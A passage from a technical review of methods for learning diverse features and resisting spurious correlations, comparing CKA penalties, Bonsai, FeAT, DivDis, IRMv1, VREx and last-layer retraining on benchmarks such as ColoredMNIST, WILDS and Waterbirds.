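CKA = Σ KₐᵦLₐᵦ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high when both networks treat the same pairs of images as alike. Reordering the units of a network leaves K unchanged, so it cannot lower the penalty. (The thesis prints the numerator with its transposes in other places, which would lose this property. The version here is the standard one and fits the description in the text.)

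Each new network is trained to minimise its classification loss plus γ times its CKA with one earlier network, drawn at random for each batch because comparing it with all of them would have taken too much memory. The penalty beat CAT by 5.9 points. Yunis reports the best result from a search over layers and values of γ, which favours the penalty somewhat, but the gain is much larger than the uncertainty.

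To save time, Yunis trained on only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Telling 10 classes apart requires few features, which leaves unusually many for a diversity penalty to recover. The penalty might add less to networks trained on all 1,000 classes, such as Zhang and Bottou's, which already transfer much better to CIFAR-100. As with CAT, the experiment tested transfer, not resistance to a reversed shortcut.

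### Language models

Yunis then trained small language models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the vocabulary but covers other topics. Ensembles of six models with different seeds predicted the Wikipedia text better than one model three times as wide, although they were slightly worse on the stories. None of the diversity methods clearly improved on those ensembles. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia, where lower is better:

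| How the six models differ | Loss (uncertainty) |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 7.68 (0.02) |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 (0.03) |
| Four variants of the CKA penalty | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions: Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 (0.02) |
| Reward for different predictions: squared difference | 7.69 (0.01) |
| Reward for different predictions: correct token only | 7.66 (0.02) |
| More weight on earlier models' errors | 7.66 (0.01) |
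| More weight on the largest errors only | 7.65 (0.02) |
| More weight where earlier models were uncertain | 7.65 (0.03) |
| More weight on the most uncertain tokens only | 7.65 (0.02) |

The CKA variants compared only the most similar layers, pooled the tokens of each passage, compared tokens individually, or randomly projected the representations into fewer dimensions. The rewards for making different predictions follow *negative correlation learning*, an older method that subtracts a measure of disagreement from the ensemble's loss. The methods in the last four rows resemble boosting, but they keep every token in the loss. The method based on errors, for example, gives each token a weight of 1 + γ(1 − p), where p is the probability an earlier model gave the correct token.

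Yunis also compared ways of weighting the ensemble's members. For models trained with more weight on the most uncertain tokens, the loss was 7.68 with equal weights, 7.69 with weights based on uncertainty and 7.67 with weights based on disagreement. The first results table lists the same kind of ensemble at 7.65, so the thesis's figures for it differ by as much as the largest apparent gain over random seeds.

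The CKA penalty failed even though it made the models' representations less similar. The gradients of the prediction loss remained as similar across models as before. Yunis concludes that the models had rearranged their internal representations while making much the same predictions. In the image models, the penalty changed the gradients too, possibly because classifying a few kinds of image leaves spare capacity, whereas predicting the next token uses most of a small model's capacity.

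Rewarding different predictions avoids this problem, but a model gets the same reward whether it differs because it has found another valid pattern or because it is wrong. Giving more weight to hard tokens has a similar weakness, since some are hard simply because nothing in the text predicts them.

These results come from small models on a very difficult test. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens. Results from models that predict Wikipedia this poorly may not show what diversity could do for stronger models.

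### Satisfying the penalty with a useless feature

As printed in To and colleagues' paper, the prototype penalty uses the raw prototypes, while the distance D first scales them to unit length. Shrinking a new prototype would therefore reduce the penalty without affecting any prediction. The penalty did improve accuracy in their experiments, so training evidently did more than shrink the prototypes.

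D-BAT has a different loophole, which Pagliardini and colleagues describe. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can learn to recognise which set an image comes from, then use the first model's feature on the training images and give the opposite answer to the first model on the unlabelled ones. If the unlabelled images were taken with a different camera, for example, its colour cast would be enough for the two models to disagree on all of them, and the second model would have learned another spurious feature.

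Models that differ in substance can still all be wrong. Benoit and colleagues proved that, for some values of N, a set of N unlabelled inputs with two classes has 2N − 1 labellings that are each at most 50% accurate, and any two of them agree on at most half of the inputs. With four inputs whose true labels are 0000, the seven labellings 1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001 meet these conditions. A collection could therefore be as diverse as the penalty requires and contain no model more accurate than guessing.

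Real networks tend to learn some labellings rather than others, and Benoit and colleagues measured this tendency. They labelled images with a trained model's predictions, trained two new networks on part of those labels and recorded how often the two agreed on the remaining images. High agreement means that the labelling is of a kind networks tend to learn. On a CIFAR-10 task with a built-in shortcut, agreement was 0.83 for the true labels, 0.63 for random labels, and 0.82 and 0.81 for the predictions of the models that D-BAT and DivDis found. Yet those models classified only 60.1% and 57.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They had learned regular patterns that fit the training labels but were mostly the wrong ones for classifying the test images.

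## How much spurious information a diverse representation keeps

All of these methods reward a network for finding new features that predict the training labels, and a spurious feature can be both new and predictive. Suppose Bonsai's first round recognises cows by the grass around them. Its mistakes will then be mostly pictures of cows on beaches, and the second round can lower the loss on those pictures by detecting the sea. The resulting representation would encode two backgrounds and possibly nothing about the cow itself. The objection to training for diversity is that it keeps shortcuts along with other features, and may add some that a single run would have missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this in discussing FeAT's limitations, noting that there may be features a network should not learn.

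The seriousness of the objection depends on whether the classifier uses a spurious feature or the representation merely contains it. A feature is *present* in a representation Φ(x) if a linear probe can recover it from Φ(x). A classifier with the score w·Φ(x) *uses* the feature if changing the feature alone changes the score. A feature that is present but unused cannot cause an error, but it becomes dangerous when someone fits a new final layer to data in which it predicts the label.

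### Ordinary training already learns both kinds of feature

Diversity methods are not the only source of spurious features, since a single ERM run usually learns some as well. Chen and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of ColoredMNIST. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has two patches, one containing only noise and the other containing two features:

x₁ = y·a·v₁ + y·b·v₂.

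The perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ represent the digit and the colour. The sign a is −1 with probability α, when the digit indicates the wrong label, and +1 otherwise. The sign b is defined the same way for colour, with probability β. The digit is the invariant feature because α is the same in every environment, while β varies. ColoredMNIST corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other.

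The theorem applies to a two-layer convolutional network with a linear activation. If α and both values of β are sufficiently below ½, and α is sufficiently above the average β, then with high probability the network learns both features, and colour gains more than the digit at every step of training. The update rule shows why. At each step, the network's response to the digit grows in proportion to the average of

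a / (1 + eᵐ)

over the training examples, where m is an example's margin. The response to colour grows in the same way, with b in place of a. All margins start near zero, so the first increments are proportional to the averages of a and b, which are 0.5 for the digit and 0.7 for colour. Both features therefore grow, and colour initially grows 1.4 times as fast.

The increments shrink as the margins rise. With unlimited data and negligible noise, the two contributions to the score converge to log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the digit and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour. These are the weights that Bayes' rule gives to two independent clues that are correct 75% and 85% of the time. The trained network has a usable digit feature, but its prediction follows colour whenever the two disagree.

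Both features in this model are equally easy to compute, so the theorem covers the strength of a correlation but not simplicity bias. In MNIST-CIFAR, the shortcut is much simpler than the other feature and perfectly reliable in training, and networks can largely fail to learn the other feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that this is an extreme case. If the spurious correlation was weaker than 100%, or the difference in complexity was smaller, a new final layer could decode the invariant feature with high accuracy. On coloured digits, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy even where the original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

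Whether a network keeps a spurious feature also depends on how well the feature predicts the label. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned a spurious feature that was weakly correlated with the label but forgot it later in training, while they kept a strongly correlated one.

Training methods designed to resist spurious correlations may not produce much better features than ERM. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared their features using *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which refits the final layer on held-out data where the spurious correlation does not hold. ERM features were highly competitive on several image and text problems. The choice of architecture and pretraining greatly affected feature quality.

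### Predicting the environment from the features

Chen and colleagues used DFR to measure invariant features in the WILDS representations, and a variant called DFR-s to measure spurious ones. DFR-s fits a linear classifier to the frozen features, but the classifier predicts the environment instead of the task label. The environments are the demographic groups mentioned in CivilComments, the years and regions of the satellite images in FMoW, and the camera locations in iWildCam. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

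| Dataset and measure | What the probe predicts | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (%) | Task label (DFR) | 77.3 (0.5) | 77.1 (0.9) | 77.3 (0.6) |
| | Environment (DFR-s) | 82.2 (0.1) | 81.3 (1.9) | 79.6 (0.4) |
| FMoW, worst-group accuracy (%) | Task label (DFR) | 42.0 (1.9) | 43.3 (0.8) | 43.5 (1.3) |
| | Environment (DFR-s) | 56.2 (0.6) | 58.6 (1.2) | 57.7 (0.8) |
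| iWildCam, macro F1 | Task label (DFR) | 23.2 (0.2) | 21.4 (0.4) | 23.5 (0.5) |
| | Environment (DFR-s) | 52.4 (0.3) | 50.9 (0.2) | 52.3 (0.4) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that FeAT reduces overfitting to spurious features. The CivilComments result supports this, since FeAT's environment score is 2.7 points below ERM's, a difference much larger than the noise. But on FMoW, FeAT raised the environment score by 1.5 points (about 2.5 standard errors) and Bonsai raised it by 2.4 (about 3 standard errors). On iWildCam, Bonsai lowered both scores, so it probably lost information of every kind.

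Every difference from ERM is smaller than three points in either direction. By this measure, the extra rounds changed little about how much environment information the representation holds. Most of what the probe could detect was already in the ERM features.

FeAT's largest gain was on CivilComments, where its features scored 68.1% with an ordinary final layer and ERM features scored 55.5%. With DFR, both scored 77.3%. The ERM features evidently contained as much usable information about toxicity, but an ordinary final layer used it less effectively, which helps to explain the gain.

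The iWildCam scores are the least reliable. The standard DFR code did not converge on that dataset, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version and fitted it partly on test data. Even with that advantage, the probe scored only 23.2 on ERM features, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary final layer, which suggests that it did not extract all the information in the features.

### What the probe can and cannot show

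A high DFR-s score shows that a linear classifier could predict the environment from the representation, but it does not show that the representation contains a spurious feature. In Camelyon17, for example, the stain may identify the hospital, but the hospital does not predict the label.

The probe can also completely miss a shortcut, such as colour in ColoredMNIST, the feature that makes ERM fail at test. About half the digits are red and half green in both training environments, so colour alone gives no information about the environment. Colour and digit point to the same label in 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other, so even a probe that combined the two perfectly would identify the environment only 52.5% of the time.

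A baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. A pretrained language model probably distinguishes words for religions and ethnic groups before it sees any comments labelled for toxicity. Part of the 82% on CivilComments may therefore come from pretraining, and probing the classifier's features before it is trained on CivilComments would show how much.

Finally, the probe measures whether a representation contains information, not whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output weights on these values are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, but that value has no effect on the output.

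Trained networks show the same mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, and compared probes with *patching*, which means replacing part of a network's internal state and checking whether its answer changes. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the state that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same parts did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A low probe score for a spurious feature therefore does not guarantee that the network ignores it.

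*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a further ambiguity, which is that a probe may succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. On CivilComments, for instance, it might detect a comment's topic rather than the group the comment mentions.

Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention. *Amnesic probing* removes the information a probe has found and measures whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how much a property mattered for the task. Shah and colleagues also tested use when they shuffled digits and photographs. The ColoredMNIST test environment does the same, because it reverses colour's relation to the label but leaves the digit's unchanged.

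### Which feature the final layer follows

At test, the digit points to the right label in 75% of ColoredMNIST images and colour in 10%. Suppose that a classifier reads both correctly and sides with the digit in a share s of the images where they conflict. Its expected accuracy is then

10% + 65% × s.

A classifier that always follows colour scores 10%, and one that always follows the digit scores 75%. A score well below 50% is therefore evidence that the representation contains colour information and that the classifier uses it, because a classifier that did not use colour would not be expected to do worse than guessing.

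Both Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues froze several representations and fitted different final layers to them. The figures are test accuracies in per cent:

| How the final layer was trained | Bonsai features (Zhang and colleagues) | ERM features (Chen and colleagues) | Bonsai features (Chen and colleagues) | FeAT features (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.6 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 |
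| IRMv1 | 69.9 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| VREx | 69.9 | 66.0 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| IGA | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Fishr | 69.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| CLOvE | 68.4 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.4 | – | – | – |

A network trained on images without colour reached 72.1% accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 72.0% in Chen and colleagues'. A final layer trained on Bonsai or FeAT features with an OOD objective usually came within a few points of that, while one trained on the same features with ERM relied on colour. By the formula above, when digit and colour conflicted, the predictions of ERM on Bonsai features matched the digit in about 40% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and about 2% in Chen and colleagues'. With the OOD objectives, predictions matched the digit in roughly 90% of such cases.

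The features were identical within each column, so the differences there come entirely from the final layer. Keeping the colour feature did little harm when the final layer was trained with an OOD objective, but a great deal when it was trained only to minimise the training loss. The ordinary network in the ERM column had also learned the digit, since an OOD objective raised its accuracy from 12.4% to between 59.8% and 67.7%. The richer representations added up to about ten points more.

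Spectral decoupling does not compare environments, so its penalty does not identify colour as the unreliable feature. Zhang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose when to stop training, and they note that further training with this method moves the final layer away from the right solution. The 70.4% therefore depends on a stopping point that a user without test labels could not identify.

That selection rule probably also explains much of the gap between 35.6% and 11.2% for ERM on Bonsai features. An untrained network scores about 50% at test, and accuracy falls as the network comes to rely on colour, so choosing the stopping point on test data favours stopping before the network relies fully on colour. Plain ERM networks showed a gap in the same direction, with 27.3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 17.1% in Chen and colleagues', so Bonsai itself is unlikely to be the cause.

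The set-ups also differed in network size and learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used two hidden layers of 390 units and a learning rate of 0.0005, while Chen and colleagues used a four-layer network with 256 hidden units per layer and a learning rate of 0.001. The length of Bonsai's second round in the re-run is unclear, because Chen and colleagues' text gives 500 passes over the data and their table gives 150. These possible causes are untested, but they do not affect the main result, since in both papers ERM followed colour much more than the OOD objectives did.

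The same effect appears within a single method, FeAT. Its second-round classifier reached 70.6% test accuracy. When Chen and colleagues discarded the classifier's final layer and fitted a new one by ERM to the two-round features, accuracy fell to 17.3%. The original layer, unlike the new one, had been trained with an objective that emphasised images where colour failed to predict the label.

In the third round, accuracy fell to 10.1%, this time because the features themselves changed. The second round's final layer, applied to the altered features, correctly classified only 43.8% of the images it had previously got right. Training had therefore damaged the digit feature, or at least encoded it in a way the old final layer could no longer use. A method meant to accumulate features can lose the invariant one while relearning the shortcut.

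### Why taking the second feature is not enough

If networks learn the shortcut first, a simple remedy would be to discard the first feature and use the next. Predict then Interpolate (PI; Bao and colleagues, 2021) works roughly this way, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as closely related to Bonsai's discovery rounds. PI scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST, slightly more than any OOD objective applied to Bonsai features.

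They then tested it on the variant in which the digit predicts the label better than colour does. In Chen and colleagues' version, the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. PI fell to 51.0%, even though this problem should be easier because the most predictive feature is now the invariant one. ERM on frozen Bonsai features rose from 35.6% to 71.7%, and the six other objectives scored between 71.9% and 84.0%.

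The best round of FeAT differs between datasets, so always choosing the same round is unreliable. The second round was the best on the original dataset, but on the variant, test accuracy over four rounds was 73.5%, 17.3%, 85.4% and 12.5%, so the second was nearly the worst. A rich representation keeps both features, which avoids having to guess the right round, but choosing between the features then requires some other information.

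### Harm when the invariant feature is stronger

The variant also shows that a spurious feature can lower accuracy without being the best predictor. Using the same three-round FeAT features, Chen and colleagues obtained 76.1% with an ERM final layer and 84.7% with VREx. A network trained without colour reached 86.6%. The ERM final layer relied mainly on the digit, but colour still lowered its accuracy by about ten points. One likely reason is that some handwritten digits are hard to read, so the digit feature contributes only a small score for those images and colour can outweigh it.

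Even a perfect invariant feature may not prevent this. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses *max-margin* classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose that shape separates the classes perfectly, and that the nearest examples lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Suppose also that colour has a value of 1 in the direction of the correct label on those examples. Tilting the classifier towards colour by an angle θ changes their distance to

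cos θ + sin θ.

At θ = 0.1 this distance is 1.09. The tilt reduces the contribution from shape by 0.005 and adds 0.1 from colour, so the max-margin classifier uses colour even though shape alone is enough to avoid errors. This argument holds only if colour matches the label on the examples nearest the boundary, and the examples where colour fails are far enough away to stay outside the margin after the tilt.

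*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) provides direct evidence of such harm in pretrained networks. It ranked a ResNet-50's neurons by how strongly they responded to the background, and fitted linear classifiers to those that responded least. A classifier on the best 50 neurons had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than one on the whole representation, and some improvement remained with up to 260 of the 2,048 neurons. For RegNetY, another image network, the improvement lasted up to at least 1,000 neurons.

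The same procedure did not help with DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images. Its neurons probably mix background and object information, so removing neurons cannot separate the two. Pruning can therefore remove a spurious feature only if the network stores that feature in separate neurons.

### Keep, discard or dilute

Zhang and Bottou recommend keeping every feature. Their Camelyon17 results are consistent with this, since ERM and VREx final layers scored almost the same on joined features, but Camelyon17 has no hospital shortcut for the final layer to exploit. ColoredMNIST is a harder test, and keeping every feature and then applying ERM fails there.

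Arjovsky and colleagues, and the large literature on invariance that followed, aim to discard whatever is not invariant. This conflicts less with Zhang and Bottou's position than it seems to, because the discarding can happen in the final layer. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the final layer changes how much the spurious attribute contributes to the output but leaves it just as easy to read from the representation. Bonsai with VREx works this way, keeping colour in the representation for possible later use but giving it little weight.

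To discard spurious features, a training method needs evidence about which features are unreliable. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared IRM, the method that IRMv1 approximates, with a classifier trained on greyscale images. IRM was 10 points behind with 500 training examples, and the gap narrowed with 2,000. In synthetic data, invariant learning did poorly when the environments did not differ in a way that exposed the spurious feature. Learning more features does not provide this evidence. If colour matched the label equally often in every training environment, an OOD objective would have no basis for favouring the digit, even with a perfect representation.

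Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, question whether models need to discard spurious features. They note that invariance methods have performed poorly on real datasets, possibly because they need many environments and are difficult to optimise. They argue for keeping many different spurious features instead, so that each has less influence on the prediction. This requires several spurious features whose errors do not all favour the same wrong answer. ColoredMNIST cannot test the idea because its only spurious feature, colour, fails in the same direction on most test images.

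## Choosing among the retained features

Training a model to favour the digit over colour in ColoredMNIST requires information that the pooled training set does not contain. This can be a record of which environment each example came from, or a few labelled examples on which the colour shortcut fails.

### Two features and two environments

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces ColoredMNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1. The digit X₁ equals Y 75% of the time in both training environments, while the colour X₂ equals Y 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Suppose the classifier's score is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ and its loss is half the squared difference between the score and Y.

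ERM pools the environments, so only average correlations matter. The digit's correlation with the label is 0.5, colour's is 0.7, and their correlation with each other is 0.35. The loss is lowest where

w₁ + 0.35w₂ = 0.5 and 0.35w₁ + w₂ = 0.7,

which gives w₁ = 0.29 and w₂ = 0.60. This classifier follows colour whenever the two features disagree.

When the environments are taken separately, a classifier that uses only the digit should give it a weight of 0.5 in both. A classifier that uses only colour should give it a weight of 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. No single weight for colour suits both environments, and OOD objectives penalise this mismatch.

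*IRMv1*, from Arjovsky and colleagues, multiplies the whole scoring function φ by a number w and penalises any environment in which moving w away from 1 would change the loss:

Σₑ [Lₑ(φ) + λ·(dLₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

If every derivative is zero, no environment would benefit from more confident or less confident scores. In the two-bit example, the derivative in an environment where colour has correlation c with the label is

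w₁² + w₂² − 0.5w₁ + c·w₂(w₁ − 1).

For this to be zero at both c = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the last term must be zero, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1. Setting w₁ = 1 leaves 0.5 + w₂² = 0, which has no solution. Setting w₂ = 0 leaves w₁ = 0.5, which is the digit classifier, or w₁ = 0. The digit classifier has the lower loss, so a strict penalty gives weights of 0.5 and 0.

*VREx*, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalises differences in the losses themselves:

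Σₑ Lₑ + β·Var(L₁, …, Lₘ).

With β = 0 this is ERM, and as β grows, differences between the losses come to dominate the objective. In the example, the losses are equal only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 2. The second option has a loss of at least 1.5, so VREx also gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.

In practice λ is finite. Minimising the IRMv1 loss numerically for these two environments gives the following weights, with the resulting loss in an environment where colour is right only 10% of the time:

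| Objective | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss when colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.985 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| IRMv1, λ = 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Exact invariance | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 |

The classifier still uses some colour even under a heavy penalty. At the invariant solution the penalty is at its minimum, so its slope is zero, but relying slightly on colour still lowers the training loss. The sum of the loss and the penalty is therefore always lowest when the classifier uses a little colour.

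IRMv1 can also select the wrong solution. Kamath and colleagues changed the example so that the digit is right 90% of the time, and colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The derivatives are zero at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0, as intended, but also at w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.33. The second pair has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it. Its loss is 0.38 when colour reverses, worse than ERM's 0.28. More environments of this kind would not rule this solution out, because it makes the derivative zero for every value of c. With squared loss, such a solution exists whenever the digit is right more than about 85% of the time.

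VREx avoids this problem, since equal losses would require either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1.25, and the latter gives a high loss. On the image version of the changed task, Chen and colleagues found that VREx beat IRMv1 by 2.4 to 7.4 points on all four representations they tried. However, VREx can penalise the right classifier, because an invariant classifier need not have equal losses across environments. If one hospital's labels are noisier than another's, for example, the right classifier has a higher loss there.

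### What the penalties do to a network's features

A network has to learn its features as well as weight them, and it learns them poorly when trained with OOD objectives. Chen and colleagues showed that when IRMv1 is applied to their simplified two-layer network with small random initial weights and a large enough λ, training drives the penalty almost to zero while the network's responses to both digit and colour stay negligible. This holds for any number of environments. It probably happens because the zero solution satisfies the constraint exactly, as w₁ = w₂ = 0 does in the two-bit example, and a network with small random weights starts close to it.

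After ERM pretraining, the effect of IRMv1 depends on what the network has already learned. If both features are well learned, the next step of IRMv1 strengthens the digit feature and weakens the colour feature. If pretraining has left the digit feature negligible, the same step weakens it further. Both proofs assume a linear activation and cover only one step of training, so they don't establish where training ends. The paper's simulations show the same pattern over longer runs.

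Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this. On ColoredMNIST, six OOD objectives scored between 43.9% and 54.0% when training started from random weights, about the same as guessing. With ERM pretraining, five of the six scored between 63.7% and 69.3%. But Zhang and colleagues used test data to choose the length of pretraining, and pretraining for too long could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

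Zhang and colleagues then tested the best possible starting point, a network trained on digits without colour, which had learned only the invariant feature. They continued training it on the coloured images with each of the six objectives, using the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy fell as the network shifted towards using colour. They offer two explanations: the constraint may have wrong solutions like the one Kamath and colleagues found, or the penalties may be too weak to prevent the shift. The second seems more likely for IRMv1, because the wrong solution does not exist in the two-bit example when the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. However, that calculation assumes squared loss and unlimited data, neither of which applied in the experiment.

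Freezing the representation prevents further training from erasing the digit feature, although the final layer can still shift weight towards colour. On Camelyon17, IRMv1, VREx and CLOvE all reached about 78% with the two-round Bonsai representation frozen, but only 71.6% to 74.0% when training could change it. The benefit was smaller on ColoredMNIST, where four of the six objectives improved and VREx and Fishr lost less than a point.

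### When the environments cannot settle the choice

With only one environment, training with either penalty gives the same result as ERM. The variance of a single loss is zero, and the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is zero at the best-fitting classifier because rescaling its scores cannot reduce the loss.

If colour also matches the label perfectly, so that X₁ = X₂ = Y in every training example, even ERM does not favour either feature. Any two weights that sum to 1 give a loss of zero, including all the weight on the digit or all of it on colour. Adding more examples of the same kind, or more environments in which colour is just as reliable, would not change this. As on MNIST-CIFAR, which feature the network uses then depends only on its bias towards simpler features.

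Even environments that differ may not pick out a unique set of features. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set of variables that contains all the direct causes of Y and no effects of Y is invariant. The direct causes are therefore only the smallest invariant set, and even this requires two conditions on the environments. The extra variables matter when looking for causes, but they don't harm prediction. The conditions in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) are closer to the problem here. Leaving out an invariant predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious one must make the environments differ, and spurious predictors must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing invariant one.

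In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed classification with IRM and several alternatives. They found that, even in the linear case, the optimal solution fails to recover the invariant predictor more often than it succeeds.

How much data is enough depends on how much the environments differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures this with a separation γ, which is roughly how far the average value of a spurious feature moves between environments when the invariant features stay fixed. If k of the d dimensions of the input are invariant and there are E environments, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

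k(d − k) / (E·γ²).

Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data required, and a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. At γ = 0 no amount of data is enough. As a quick check, the paper suggests computing the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments. In the first two-bit example the range is 0 for the digit and 0.2 for colour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text, builds its training environments with shortcuts of different strengths to create this kind of separation.

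The formula rests on strong assumptions: the data are Gaussian, the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and those features have the same distribution in every environment. The differences between environments must also cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. The paper's synthetic experiments use d = 20 and k = 4, which would require 17 environments, but the default is four, so they illustrate the general pattern without testing the theorem.

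The image experiments are also hard to interpret. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the paper raises diversity from "low" to "high" by weakening the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68% to 84%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the problem becoming easier. On ColoredMNIST with γ = 0, the environments are identical and contain no information about which feature is spurious. IRM still reached 61% worst-group accuracy, against ERM's 54%, so its penalty must have helped in some other way.

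The same paper proves that, for some problems, a moderate number of examples is enough for an exhaustive search but not for any efficient algorithm, provided that a particular sparse-recovery problem is hard. The paper assumes this hardness rather than deriving it from a standard conjecture. The result concerns worst cases, and some kinds of structure make the search easy, for example when a few stable features stand out from spurious ones whose correlations visibly change.

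### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Choosing among the retained features is much easier with a small dataset in which the shortcut fails. In the two-bit example, if colour agrees with the label half the time, its correlation with the label is zero, and ordinary least squares gives weights of 0.5 and 0 without any penalty.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Chen and colleagues used as a probe, chooses among the retained features by refitting the final layer of a network trained by ERM. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of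 the weights lets the regression drop irrelevant features, and the strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.

The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and its shortcut is that negation words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictory pairs.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
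| CelebA | 46.9 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

DFR roughly matches GroupDRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only for a small validation set, while GroupDRO needs them for the whole training set. DFR lowers average accuracy somewhat, because the shortcut helps on most examples. The average fell from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments and from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

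DFR can work only if ERM has already learned the invariant features, as it evidently had on Waterbirds. A network trained on data in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. Even when the background always matched in training, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which is probably where they learned many of their bird features.

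Changing only the last layer has a limited effect. An ImageNet network classifies 21.4% of images whose shape and texture conflict by shape. Refitting the last layer on images stripped of their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Information can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

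Later work found that retraining the last layer helped even if the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training set, but the reason was unclear. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards one point, but their experiments did not support this explanation. They had reasoned that held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a classifier fitted to them might be less biased. However, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of four benchmarks.

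The benefit of DFR comes mainly from the group-balanced data, and retraining is a way to use that data with little compute. When the held-out set actually had the same group balance as the training set, retraining brought no improvement over ERM, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply with better balance. Some variants that use no group labels balance the groups indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to held-out examples on which the ERM model assigns a low probability to the correct class, and these tend to come from the minority groups.

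### A few labels from the target

DivDis, which trains several heads to make independent predictions, needs even fewer labels because it only has to choose between classifiers that are already trained. Every head predicts the training data almost perfectly, so Lee and colleagues use target images to choose between them. They rank the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, label the few at the top and keep the head that gets the most right.

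With two heads and two classes, a label on an image where the heads disagree shows which head is right about that image. If the better head is right on 90% of these images, one randomly chosen label identifies it 90% of the time, and the majority of five labels identifies it 99% of the time. Labeling an image where the heads agree doesn't help choose between them.

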